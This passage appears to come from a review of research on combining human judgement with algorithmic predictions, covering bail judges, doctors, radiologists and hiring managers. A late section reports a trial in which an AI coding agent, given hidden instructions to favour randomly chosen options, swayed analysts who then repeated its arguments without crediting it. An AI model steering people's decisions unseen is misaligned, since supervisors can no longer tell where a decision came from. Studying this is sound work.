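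Suppose there are eight such pairs, and the officer thought the defaulter riskier in all eight. If she knew nothing beyond the inputs, each ranking would be a coin toss, and the chance of getting all eight right would be

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^8=\tfrac{1}{256},$$

or about 0.4%. So she probably did know something. If she got seven right, the chance of doing at least that well by luck would be 9/256, or 3.5%. For six it would be 37/256, or 14%, which is weak evidence. Pairs with the same outcome for both borrowers are no use here, because neither ranking is correct.

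Write $X$ for the machine's inputs, $Y$ for the outcome and $\hat Y$ for the human forecast. The hypothesis under test is

$$Y \perp \hat Y \mid X,$$

which means that the forecast carries no further information about the outcome once the inputs are known. The general version of the test works with any measure of error. Alur and colleagues swap the two human forecasts within each pair with probability one half, calculate the total error, and repeat this many times. If the forecasts contain nothing beyond the inputs, the swapped versions should do about as well as the original. The p-value is roughly the share of swapped versions that do at least as well.

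Using more pairs makes the test more sensitive, but the extra pairs match less closely. An officer may then seem to have private knowledge when she is only reacting to a recorded difference between two borrowers. When a model has hundreds of inputs, close matches may not exist. The bank could then train one model with the officer's forecasts and another without them, and see which predicts better on new cases.

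The bank can also pair borrowers by score instead of by inputs. An officer who can rank two borrowers with the same score may have information the machine lacks, or she may just be making better use of inputs that the machine combines badly. In the second case, a better formula could replace her. Pairing borrowers by inputs rules out that explanation, because no formula that uses only those inputs can rank borrowers whose inputs are the same.

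Pairing borrowers on the machine's inputs also prevents most general beliefs about groups from helping the officer rank them. A belief about self-employed people, for example, cannot help if both borrowers have the same recorded occupation. But a belief about something the machine does not use can still help. If the score leaves out ethnicity and one ethnic group defaults more often, an officer who marks down everyone in that group could pass the test without knowing anything else about the borrowers. The bank can check for this by also pairing on ethnicity.

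### Patients with internal bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. A standard tool, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, estimates risk from nine facts, including pulse, blood pressure and two blood tests. Guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

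The researchers treated admission as a forecast of a bad outcome, which they defined as urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of patients had one. The table compares the doctors' decisions with two simple rules.

| Who is admitted | Share of patients admitted | Correct decisions | Share of patients with a bad outcome who are admitted |
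|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The pairing test showed that the doctors knew something the score did not include. Of 1,808 pairs, 1,543 matched on all nine facts. In 70 pairs, the doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. The doctors had admitted the patient with the bad outcome in 66 of these pairs and the other patient in 4. When the researchers used only the 1,000 closest pairs, all of them exact matches, the count was 42 to 2. Doctors can, for example, ask about blood-thinning medicine, which makes severe bleeding more likely and is not part of the score.

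This is very strong evidence that the doctors had extra information, but that information affected few decisions. Coin tosses would have got about 35 of the 70 pairs right. The doctors got 31 more right, which amounts to 62 more correct decisions among 3,616 patients. The number is small partly because they admitted almost everyone, so their decisions differed in few pairs. The test also does not account for the possibility that hospital care prevented some bad outcomes.

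Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) follow up in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* by turning the test into a method for using human judgement selectively. The method finds groups of cases that predictive algorithms cannot tell apart, and uses the expert's judgement to separate them where it adds information. They prove that this improves on any feasible algorithm for the task. In their data, algorithms often beat the humans on average, but human judgement improved predictions for some cases, and the method could identify those cases in advance. A hospital could therefore ask for a doctor's forecast in the kinds of cases where it has helped before and rely on the algorithm's score elsewhere.

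Identifying what the experts know would also help. In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) train a language model to search case texts for facts that would improve a decision made with the existing recommendation, judging each fact by how much it adds to that recommendation. In one test, they built a risk score for heart problems that deliberately left out two findings from radiology reports, and the method recovered this kind of missing information. If such a fact turns up often, an institution could record it and add it to the machine's inputs.

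### Outcomes that nobody sees

The bleeding study had a reasonable measure of the outcome both for patients who were admitted and for those who went home. A specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment, and the researchers could see whether patients who went home came back. Most institutions see outcomes only for cases decided one way, which is known as the selective labels problem. A bank finds out whether someone defaults only if it lends to him, and courts have the same difficulty with people they detain.

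Missing outcomes can make a well-informed official's decisions look wrong. Suppose 100 defendants have the same low score. The judge detains ten who were carrying one-way tickets abroad, eight of whom would have fled. She releases the other 90, and five of them miss a hearing. In the court's records, the failure rate for this score is 5 in 90, or 5.6%, but it would have been 13% if all 100 had been released. An evaluator who applied the 5.6% to the ten detained people would wrongly conclude that nearly all of those detentions were mistakes.

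One response is to calculate the results twice, first assuming that every detained person would have misbehaved if released, and then that none would have. This is safe, but we may learn almost nothing from it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, applied this method to a city's bail judges and could conclude only that between 0% and 98% of them did worse than the algorithm.

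Comparing lenient and strict judges gives more precise answers. If a court assigns cases more or less at random, its judges see similar defendants, so lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would have detained, and researchers can observe how those people behave. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used this idea with about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on the people whom judges had released. Then, among those released by the most lenient judges, they had the model choose the riskiest to detain until the release rate matched that of stricter judges. Because they knew how all of these people had behaved, they could compare the results of the model's choices with those of the stricter judges.

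In citywide simulations, using the model instead of judges' decisions reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or reduced detentions by up to 41.9% without increasing missed dates. These figures depend on estimates of how detained people would have behaved. The study also compares the model with judges who did not have its predictions, so it cannot show what happens when a judge sees a score and overrides it.

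### Judges who override a bail algorithm

Angelova and colleagues studied such overrides in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Each judge received a report with risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

To separate a judge's skill from her leniency, the researchers compared her decisions with the algorithm's at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 80 miss a hearing or are arrested again. If she had released the 80 with the lowest scores, 11 would have. Her discretion therefore raised the misconduct rate from 13.75% to 17.5%, or by 3.75 percentage points. A judge who released more defendants than the algorithm recommended, but ranked them exactly as the score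 does, would not raise the rate by this measure.

Some of the 80 people with the lowest scores were detained, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues estimated this by comparing judges, whom the court assigned almost at random within each shift. For each of the 62 judges, they plotted the misconduct rate among released defendants against the share of defendants released. They then fitted a line and extended it to a release rate of 100%, which gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants. They repeated this for defendants below each score cut-off to estimate the algorithm's results at different release rates.

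On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% and 10% in the version for the *Review of Economic Studies*.

The finding about the majority is firmer than the other two. The 90% estimate has a standard error of about 6 points, so the share of judges who beat the algorithm could plausibly be close to zero or as high as 20%. The comparison with random release is less certain still, with a standard error of 14 points. That comparison depends on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have misbehaved if released, compared with 15.9% of those actually released. The difference is not much larger than the uncertainty in the estimate.

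Still, a judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise, so the differences between judges were not just luck. The researchers therefore divided the judges into a better and a worse group. The better group included every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so it probably included some who did not beat it.

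The groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Experience, gender, race, political party and legal training did not predict which group a judge was in. Judges who had been police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, though this estimate is imprecise because there were so few judges.

The main difference seems to be how the judges used information outside the score. The researchers built a second algorithm that used the same information as the first to predict each judge's decisions. Judges in the better group did better than this imitation, which suggests that they were adding something useful. Judges in the worse group did worse than their imitation, so whatever they added was mostly noise. For example, they gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to warnings in the report that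 did predict misconduct. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

In a survey, judges in the worse group placed far more importance on demographic factors such as race, while those in the better group placed more on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. This is close to the distinction between general expectations and case information, and it suggests that the better judges relied more on case information. The evidence is only suggestive, because judges may not accurately report how they decide.

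The setting also limited what these judges could know. They usually decided from the written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. Judges who question defendants or hear from a prosecutor might have more to add.

### When an override reflects a different aim

A judge who departs from a score may have predicted the outcome correctly but cared about something else. Suppose a judge correctly puts one defendant's risk of misconduct at 25% and another's at 20%. She releases the first because he is the only carer of three children, and detains the second. An evaluator who looks only at misconduct will count this as bad prediction, an error Kleinberg and colleagues call "omitted-payoff bias".

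Comparing a judge with the algorithm at her own release rate accounts for differences in general leniency, but not for this case, in which she applies different thresholds to different people. Angelova and colleagues partly address this problem. In the city they studied, the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge who favours carers is departing from her legal task even if her predictions are good. They also checked whether the judges cared more about some kinds of misconduct than others. When they weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The results were similar when they counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent arrests. The worse group also did not seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness, since the judges who predicted better tended to have smaller racial disparities.

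Judges do respond to other aims, however. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. The judges' information is unlikely to have improved for just a few weeks, so the change probably reflects the political risk of releasing someone who then commits a crime.

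*Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (Feng, Hong and colleagues, 2024) shows that different aims can also distort comparisons between a machine and a whole profession. Suppose two doctors are equally skilled, but the cautious one flags 95% of ill patients and 50% of healthy ones, while the other flags 50% and 5%. On average they flag 72.5% of the ill and 27.5% of the healthy, so a machine that flags 75% of the ill and 25% of the healthy looks better. But the machine might find only 92% of the ill if it were set to flag 50% of the healthy, and only 45% if it were set to flag 5%, so each doctor would be better than the machine at her own level of caution.

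Feng and colleagues therefore compared each doctor with a machine, using records of health checks for couples in China who were planning a pregnancy. The doctors judged whether an abnormal birth was likely. On average they wrongly flagged 24% of normal pregnancies, but some flagged almost every patient and others almost none. The machine did better than 46.1% of the doctors, by a test that allowed for the small number of cases each had seen. Replacing only those doctors with the machine raised the share of abnormal births detected by 46.6% and reduced false alarms by 10.1%. The method still assumes that a doctor applies the same threshold to all her patients, so it has the same gap as the bail study.

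An institution can close much of this gap by asking officials for a probability before they decide. It can then test the forecast against the outcome and discuss the threshold separately. If it has only decisions, it should be cautious about calling a departure from the score an error, especially where officials may legitimately pursue several aims. The pairing test is less affected by this problem. Swapping decisions within a pair does not change how many people are admitted or detained, so the result does not depend on how much worse one kind of error is than the other. But if an official's decisions mostly reflect other aims, she may fail the test even though she could have predicted the outcome.

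### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Hiring has selective labels too, because a firm never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a computerised test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could still choose whom to hire. The study defined an exception as a case where a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one was available. The main measure of success was how long new workers stayed in the job.

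After the firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 15% longer. If managers made exceptions because they knew something useful about the applicants, those who made more exceptions should have had workers who stayed longer. Instead, among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who made more exceptions had workers who left sooner. This suggests that many exceptions were due to bias or mistakes. But a manager might prefer someone who works well for a year to someone who works badly for three, so the result is most convincing for firms whose main concern is turnover.

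Overrides do not necessarily make things worse. Angelova and colleagues cite mixed evidence from medicine. In one study, measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from the guidelines for an irregular heart rhythm. In another, doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they knew more. Radiologists' own contextual information also affects whether a prediction helps them.

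### Randomising the score in Dane County

A court can also avoid the problem of selective labels by choosing at random which hearings come with a score, as Dane County did. The analysis Ben-Michael and colleagues published in 2025 covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial, so its results are interim.

Randomisation does not reveal the missing outcomes, but the court does not need them to measure the effect of the score. Suppose there are 1,000 hearings with the score and 1,000 without. Random assignment means that about the same number of people in each group would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, even though nobody knows that number. If the judge gives signature bonds to 560 of these people with the score and 550 without it, she must have imposed needless cash bail on ten fewer people with the score. The unknown total cancels out:

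$$\text{change in needless cash bail}=-\,\text{change in correct signature bonds}.$$

The method requires that the score affect defendants only through the judge's decision. It would fail if, for example, the judge told defendants their scores and this changed their behavior.

The score made no significant difference to either kind of error, and the judge did not get better at choosing which recommendations to override. One reason may be that seeing the tool's recommendation changed few of her decisions. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, similarly concludes that decision aids have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

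The judge made the decision in every hearing in the trial, so the researchers could only put limits on how well the tool would have done alone. They could see whether a person got into trouble whenever the judge gave a signature bond, whatever the tool had recommended. When she imposed cash bail against the tool's advice, they couldn't see what would have happened under a signature bond, but she did this rarely enough to keep the limits fairly narrow.

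The tool alone did worse than the judge mainly because it would have imposed needless cash bail on substantially more people. It would not clearly have released more or fewer people who were then arrested again. In the longer 2024 version of the paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the tool would have made significantly more errors overall when the outcome was an arrest for violence.

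The Dane County trial and the bail study by Angelova and colleagues make different comparisons, so their results do not necessarily conflict. In the Dane County hearings without a score, the tool would have recommended cash bail in 36.5% of cases, and the judge imposed it in 25.2%. A harsher rule will produce more needless cash bail even if the predictions behind it are just as good. The trial therefore shows that the judge did better than the county's scores and rules together, but not that she was better than the scores at ranking defendants, which is what Angelova and colleagues measured. She may also have had more case information than judges who worked from a short report.

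The result also depends on how bad each error is. For new arrests, Ben-Michael and colleagues could say with confidence that the judge alone was better only if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested. For someone who worries more about new crimes, the data did not settle which was better. The tool was not clearly better at any point in the range they examined, which ran from needless bail being a hundredth as bad to its being a hundred times as bad.

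They repeated the comparison with Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, giving it the same inputs as the tool. It too would have imposed needless cash bail on substantially more people than the judge did. This is weak evidence about newer models or any model that can read the whole file.

Finally, the researchers searched for a rule about when to show the judge the score. The best one they found would show it only when the scores for missed court dates and new arrests were fairly high and the tool also flagged a risk of violence. Even this rule would have reduced the judge's error rate by only about one percentage point compared with never showing her the score.

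## How people weigh predictions against their own judgement

Seeing the score changed few of the Dane County judge's decisions. She may have given it too little weight, or she may have been right to give it little because it mostly repeated what she had already learned from the file. To tell these apart, researchers need to know how much a person changed their judgement after seeing a prediction and how much they should have changed it.

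### Two weights and a ratio

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measure this with a model that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980. The model uses the logarithms of the odds in Bayes' rule, so that pieces of evidence add instead of multiplying, and it puts a weight on each piece. Write $p$ for the official's own probability before she sees the prediction, $L$ for the likelihood ratio she gives the prediction, and $q$ for her probability afterwards. Then

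$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}=b\,\log L+d\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

An official puts weight $b$ on the prediction and weight $d$ on her own judgement. If she follows Bayes' rule, $b=d=1$ and she uses the correct $L$, which compares only cases that look the same to her.

Automation neglect means $b$ is smaller than $d$, and automation bias means $b$ is larger than $d$. Because both terms describe relative weight, someone with $b=d=0.5$ shows neither, although all her estimates are too close to 50%.

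Dependence neglect is a mistake about $L$. The official treats the prediction and her own judgement as independent, so she uses the ratio that would be right for someone who knew nothing else about the case.

The loan officer in the earlier example puts an applicant's chance of default at 25% after an interview and should refuse anyone above 40%. The applicant's score has a likelihood ratio of 4 by itself, but only 1.5 for someone who already knows what the applicant said in the interview. The table shows the officer's final estimate when $d$ is 1.

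| How she uses the score | $b$ | $L$ | Her estimate | Her decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 1 | 1.5 | 33% | Lend |
| Automation neglect | 0.5 | 1.5 | 29% | Lend |
| Automation bias | 2 | 1.5 | 43% | Refuse |
| Dependence neglect | 1 | 4 | 57% | Refuse |
| Dependence neglect and automation neglect | 0.25 | 4 | 32% | Lend |

In the last row, she ends up close to the correct 33% because two mistakes almost cancel. She exaggerates how much the score adds to the interview, then gives it a quarter of the weight she should. She may be further off in other cases, because the two mistakes will not always be the same size.

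### Why underweighting alone does no harm

Suppose the officer uses the correct ratio and gives her own judgement its full weight, but gives the score too little weight. Her new estimate then lies between her old estimate and the correct one. If it crosses the 40% threshold, the correct estimate does too. So whenever the score changes her decision, she makes the same decision an ideal user would have made. She will miss some changes she should have made, but on average she can't do worse than she would without the score. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for any threshold.

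Overweighting has no such guarantee, because it can push her estimate past the threshold when the correct estimate stays below it, as in the third row of the table.

The guarantee also fails if seeing a prediction makes her trust her own judgement less than she should. Suppose her own estimate is 35% and the score is uninformative, with a ratio of 1. If $d$ falls to 0.5, her estimate moves to 42% and she refuses a loan she should have made. If $b$ were below 0.5, she would still show automation neglect, so $b<d$ is not enough to make assistance safe.

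Dependence neglect can move an officer's estimate in the wrong direction. If applicants with three job changes usually score even worse than this man did, the correct ratio is below 1. With a ratio of 0.8, her estimate should fall from 25% to 21%. But his score is bad compared with those of all applicants, so an officer who treats it as independent evidence raises her estimate. If she gives the score less weight, her estimate rises by less, but it still rises when it should fall.

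### Counting the same evidence twice

The cost of dependence neglect is easiest to calculate for estimates of a quantity. Suppose a doctor estimates how many days a patient will stay in hospital, and her errors have a variance of 1. The machine's errors have a variance of 2. She has no general expectation to add. If she weights the two estimates by their precision, as she should when they are independent, hers gets a weight of 2/3 and the machine's gets 1/3. Write $c$ for the covariance between the two sets of errors. The variance of the combined error is

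$$\left(\tfrac23\right)^2\times 1+\left(\tfrac13\right)^2\times 2+2\times\tfrac23\times\tfrac13\times c\;\approx\;0.67+0.44\,c.$$

If they share no evidence, $c$ is 0 and the variance falls from 1 to 0.67, so the machine has helped.

Now suppose she already has all the machine's evidence. For example, she knows ten equally useful facts about the patient, and the machine uses five of them. In this case $c$ is 1 and the variance is 1.11, which is worse than the 1 she would get by ignoring the machine. Averaging the two estimates gives five of her facts twice as much weight as the other five, even though all ten are equally useful.

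In this example $c$ equals the overlap, so the machine helps her if the overlap is below 75% and harms her if it is above.

Amin and colleagues work out what happens as the machine improves but the official still treats it as independent. They find three patterns, depending on the overlap. The table applies their formulas to their three example overlaps, for an official whose general expectation is as precise as her case information. Its numbers are the machine's precision divided by that of her case information.

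| Overlap | Human alone is best | Human with machine is best | Machine alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (45%) | Never | Below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| Middle (67%) | Below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| High (85%) | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

The low range of overlap ends at one half. Above that, a weak machine makes the decision-maker's judgements worse. In the middle range, a moderately good machine helps her, and a better one should replace her. When overlap is high, assistance is never the best choice, and the institution should use either the person or the machine alone, whichever is more accurate.

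The boundary between the middle and high ranges is

$$\bar\lambda=\frac12+\frac{\tau_H}{2(\tau_0+\tau_H)},$$

where $\tau_H$ and $\tau_0$ are again the precisions of her case information and her general expectation. It is 75% when the two are equal. It approaches 100% when her general expectation is very imprecise, so for an official who knows little about such cases in general, the high range almost disappears.

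In all three patterns, a sufficiently good machine does better alone than with the official. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually wins if machines improve and people do not learn to use them better. But this result depends entirely on the official misusing the machine's predictions. An official who allowed for the overlap would never do worse than the machine alone, so the argument for replacing her is weaker if she can learn to do this. The calculation also assumes that she gives the machine the full weight it would deserve if it were independent. An official who underweights it would suffer less from double counting, as the last row of the loan table shows.

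### Radiologists with a machine's second opinion

Agarwal and colleagues ran the most detailed test of these ideas with 227 professional radiologists. They recruited most through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and the rest from a hospital group in Vietnam. The cases came from 324 past patients of Stanford University's hospitals.

The researchers showed radiologists a patient's chest X-ray alone, with an AI prediction, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The radiologists knew that the AI used only the X-ray. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier that Stanford researchers had trained on 224,316 X-rays from 65,240 patients.

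The experiment had three parts. In the first, 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 under each combination, and never saw the same patient twice. In the second, 33 radiologists read the same 60 cases under all four combinations, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient so they would forget their earlier answers. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 cases without the AI and then read them again with it. In the second and third parts, the same radiologist judged the same patient with and without the prediction, which the researchers needed to estimate $b$ and $d$.

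For each condition, participants gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, and cardiomediastinal abnormality, an abnormal appearance of the heart or the centre of the chest. The researchers used a panel of five experienced chest radiologists from Mount Sinai in New York as the standard of truth. The panel read every X-ray together with the history, and the researchers counted a condition as present if the panel's average probability was above 50%.

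By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. If one patient had a condition and another did not, the AI gave the first a higher probability of having it 85% of the time. The best combination of its predictions and the radiologists' reports would have raised this to 88%, so the reports contained information missing from the AI's predictions.

But the AI's predictions made no significant difference to participants' average accuracy. Without the predictions or the clinical history, their probabilities were about 23 percentage points from the panel's verdict. Participants did take the predictions into account, since their answers moved 18% closer to the AI's. They also took about 4% longer when they had the predictions. The clinical history, in contrast, brought their answers 4% closer to the panel's verdict.

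The average effect was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when its prediction was uncertain. They also improved the judgements of radiologists who had been unsure and worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that the condition was absent. Automation neglect alone cannot explain the harm, because a radiologist who only gives a prediction too little weight should do no worse than without it.

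To test the role of dependence neglect, Agarwal and colleagues estimated two updates for each assessment: the correct update for someone who had already read the X-ray, and the update for someone who treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. They grouped the assessments by how the two updates compared. The table shows how much the AI changed the assessments' distance from the panel's verdict, in percentage points. Negative numbers are improvements.

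| Update that treats the AI as independent | Share of assessments | Actual change in error | Change with correct use |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the right direction and no larger than the correct one | 25% | −9.5 | −20.8 |
| In the right direction but larger than the correct one | 52% | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| In the wrong direction | 23% | +4.2 | −8.5 |

The radiologists did worse in cases where treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own judgement would mislead them, and better in the other cases. Using the prediction correctly would have improved their performance in all three groups.

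In the model that best fits their behaviour, they treat the AI as independent and put a weight of 0.26 on its prediction and 0.88 on their own judgement. By this estimate, they showed both automation neglect and dependence neglect, like the loan officer in the last row of the earlier table.

The evidence for dependence neglect is stronger than the evidence that the weights differ so much. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weights of 0.26 and 0.88 using the radiologists' unaided probabilities as reported. When they instead replaced each probability with the share of similar reports in which the panel found the condition, the weights became 0.60 and 0.64, but the version with dependence neglect still fitted best.

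Some of the apparent dependence neglect may also come from radiologists taking the AI's predictions at face value. In the first part of the experiment, the predictions averaged about 31%, while the panel found the two conditions in only about 15% of cases. A radiologist who read a prediction of 30% as a real 30% chance would have taken it as a warning, when it was about average for the AI. Agarwal and colleagues say they can't tell whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a wrong idea of how the AI works. The difference matters to an institution because it could rescale the predictions before anyone sees them, but that wouldn't correct a habit of double counting.

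Open distrust of the AI does not seem to have been the main problem. About 60% of participants had used AI tools for radiology before, and in a survey at the end, only 16% thought this one was inaccurate. Offering some of them a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference to the results.

### Sending each case to one or the other

Agarwal and colleagues calculated how a hospital should use the AI's prediction to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. A radiologist costs about $10 per patient and the AI costs nothing, so the best policy depends on how harmful a missed diagnosis is.

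For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, the policy sends more cases to radiologists, up to about 51%, and in most of those the radiologist should not see the AI's prediction. When the AI was confident that the condition was absent, it did better alone than a radiologist who saw its prediction. When it was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing its prediction. The version of the policy with the fewest costly errors would save $4.90 in radiologists' time per patient compared with having them read every case.

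If radiologists used the predictions correctly, the best policy would be very different. Even if a missed diagnosis cost $10,000, the AI alone would decide 21% of cases, because a radiologist would reach the same decision in those cases. Most of the rest would go to a radiologist with the AI's prediction.

This policy comes from a calculation on the experiment's data, and no hospital tried it. A radiologist who knows the AI has handled the easy cases may read the remaining ones differently. The calculation also covers one condition at a time, but an X-ray can show several, and the AI may be confident about one and uncertain about another.

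### How far the radiology result reaches

The expert panel is a reasonable standard because most of these conditions have no definitive test, and hospitals do follow-up tests mainly on patients a radiologist has already flagged. But accuracy here means agreement with specialists, who can be wrong, and some of the results change with the choice of specialists. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the Mount Sinai panel with the pooled judgements of the other participants, the AI was more accurate than only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. This makes the claim that it beat about three quarters of them much less secure.

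The AI produces no large average gain under any of the standards used. Its effect ranges from an improvement of about 3% to a decline of about 9%. The benefit of the clinical history depends more on the standard. The panel had read the histories, so participants who had also read them were likely to agree with it more often. The benefit disappears when the standard is the pooled judgements of participants who saw only X-rays.

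The AI is also old. CheXpert dates from 2019 and uses only the image. A current model could be more accurate and could also use the doctor's notes and laboratory results, so neither the 78% figure nor the delegation policy should guide a hospital buying a system now. The findings about how people update may last longer because they concern the radiologists rather than the AI. But a better model would not necessarily be easier to use well. If it also used the patient's history, more of its evidence would overlap with what the radiologist already knew, which would increase the risk of the radiologist counting the same evidence twice.

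### What the pooled experiments show

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, update their 2024 review of human-AI experiments. The earlier review combined 370 comparisons, mostly with non-generative AI. It measured differences in standard deviations so that studies of different tasks, such as diagnosis and forecasting, could be compared. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the human or the AI.

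The October 2026 update covers 420 papers and includes almost none of the studies in the original. People working with AI did better than humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations, so an average person with AI would do better than roughly 70% of people without it. The combination again did worse than the better of humans alone or AI alone, this time by 0.35 standard deviations.

People assisted by an AI can be more accurate than people working alone but less accurate than the AI alone. Suppose people get 60% of questions right, the AI gets 80%, and people with the AI get 72%. The AI has helped them, but they have also overruled it too often or in the wrong places. An institution that compares its assisted staff only with unassisted staff will call this a success and not notice that the AI would have done better without them.

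The −0.35 figure is less certain than the 0.53. Few experiments test the AI alone, so the figure comes from 171 comparisons in 54 experiments, which may not be typical. It shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments but remains clearly negative. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination. When the human and the AI are about equally good, chance helps decide which scores higher in a given experiment, and the combination is then compared with that higher score.

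The update's limits matter more for courts and banks. It includes only generative AI, and Vaccaro and colleagues deliberately excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids, such as bail scores. The 2024 review is more relevant to those tools. Results also vary greatly between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to what a particular office should expect. Smaller experiments reported larger benefits from AI, which can be a sign that researchers publish successes more readily than failures. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

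Vaccaro and colleagues also examined when the combination did better. AI improved people's performance more when it was better than they were to begin with, and when it explained its answers. Combinations did better against both comparisons when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task. The studies also differed in other ways, so these results do not show that dividing the work or adding explanations caused the improvement. The finding about divided work fits the radiology policy, in which the hospital gives each case to either the human or the AI.

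### Analysts who followed an agent's preference

In the radiology experiment, people gave too little weight to the machine's predictions. A trial by the AI company Anthropic, published in October 2026, found the opposite when an AI agent did much of the work and argued for its choices. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that, in such work, the agent writes the code and gives advice while the expert still makes the important decisions.

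In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 analysts who specialise in measuring cause and effect to use an AI coding agent to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts had to recommend whether to expand or end the programme, and their evaluation involved four choices, each between two defensible options. One choice, which Turner (2026) describes in *AI advice and expert judgment*, was whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to spending.

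A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice, and the analysts did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where 50% would have meant it had no influence. The agent's preference made analysts who had already taken a side 53 percentage points more likely to switch. Its effect on the final recommendation was a smaller 17 points and could be due to chance. But the agent's preferences taken together predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

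When the analysts explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. If officials behave in the same way, supervisors will not be able to tell from a written statement of reasons how much of a decision came from the machine.

Both options were defensible, so accepting the agent's suggestion saved the analysts effort without making them less accurate. The trial therefore does not show that they made mistakes, and it does not necessarily show automation bias either. In the updating model, a person with no preference between two options starts with odds of 1 to 1, which is a log odds of zero. Any positive weight on the advice then determines the choice, even a weight as low as the radiologists' 0.26. It is harder to explain the analysts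 who switched sides this way, although they may not have held their first view firmly.

The trial was small and used an invented task, and KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. But these weaknesses are unlikely to explain an estimate as far from 50% as 86%. The result matters most for decisions that require a judgement about values or methods as well as a forecast. If many caseworkers use the same agent and it always leans the same way, that leaning could become the office's policy without anyone choosing it.

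### Deferring too much and too little

The radiologists deferred too little to the AI when it was confident that a condition was absent, and would have done better to accept its answer. When it was uncertain, they deferred so much that they would have done better without seeing its prediction.

Other evidence fits the same pattern. The bail judges who raised misconduct by overruling an algorithm deferred too little, as did the hiring managers who made exceptions for people who then left sooner. Both groups were experienced and had their own opinions about the case. The analysts in Anthropic's trial, who may have had no firm opinion about the choices they faced, followed the agent almost every time. People seem to defer too little when they already have a confident view and the prediction contains something new, and too much when they have no clear view or when a vague prediction repeats what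 they have already taken into account. Nobody has tested this across all of these settings, which also differ in many other ways.

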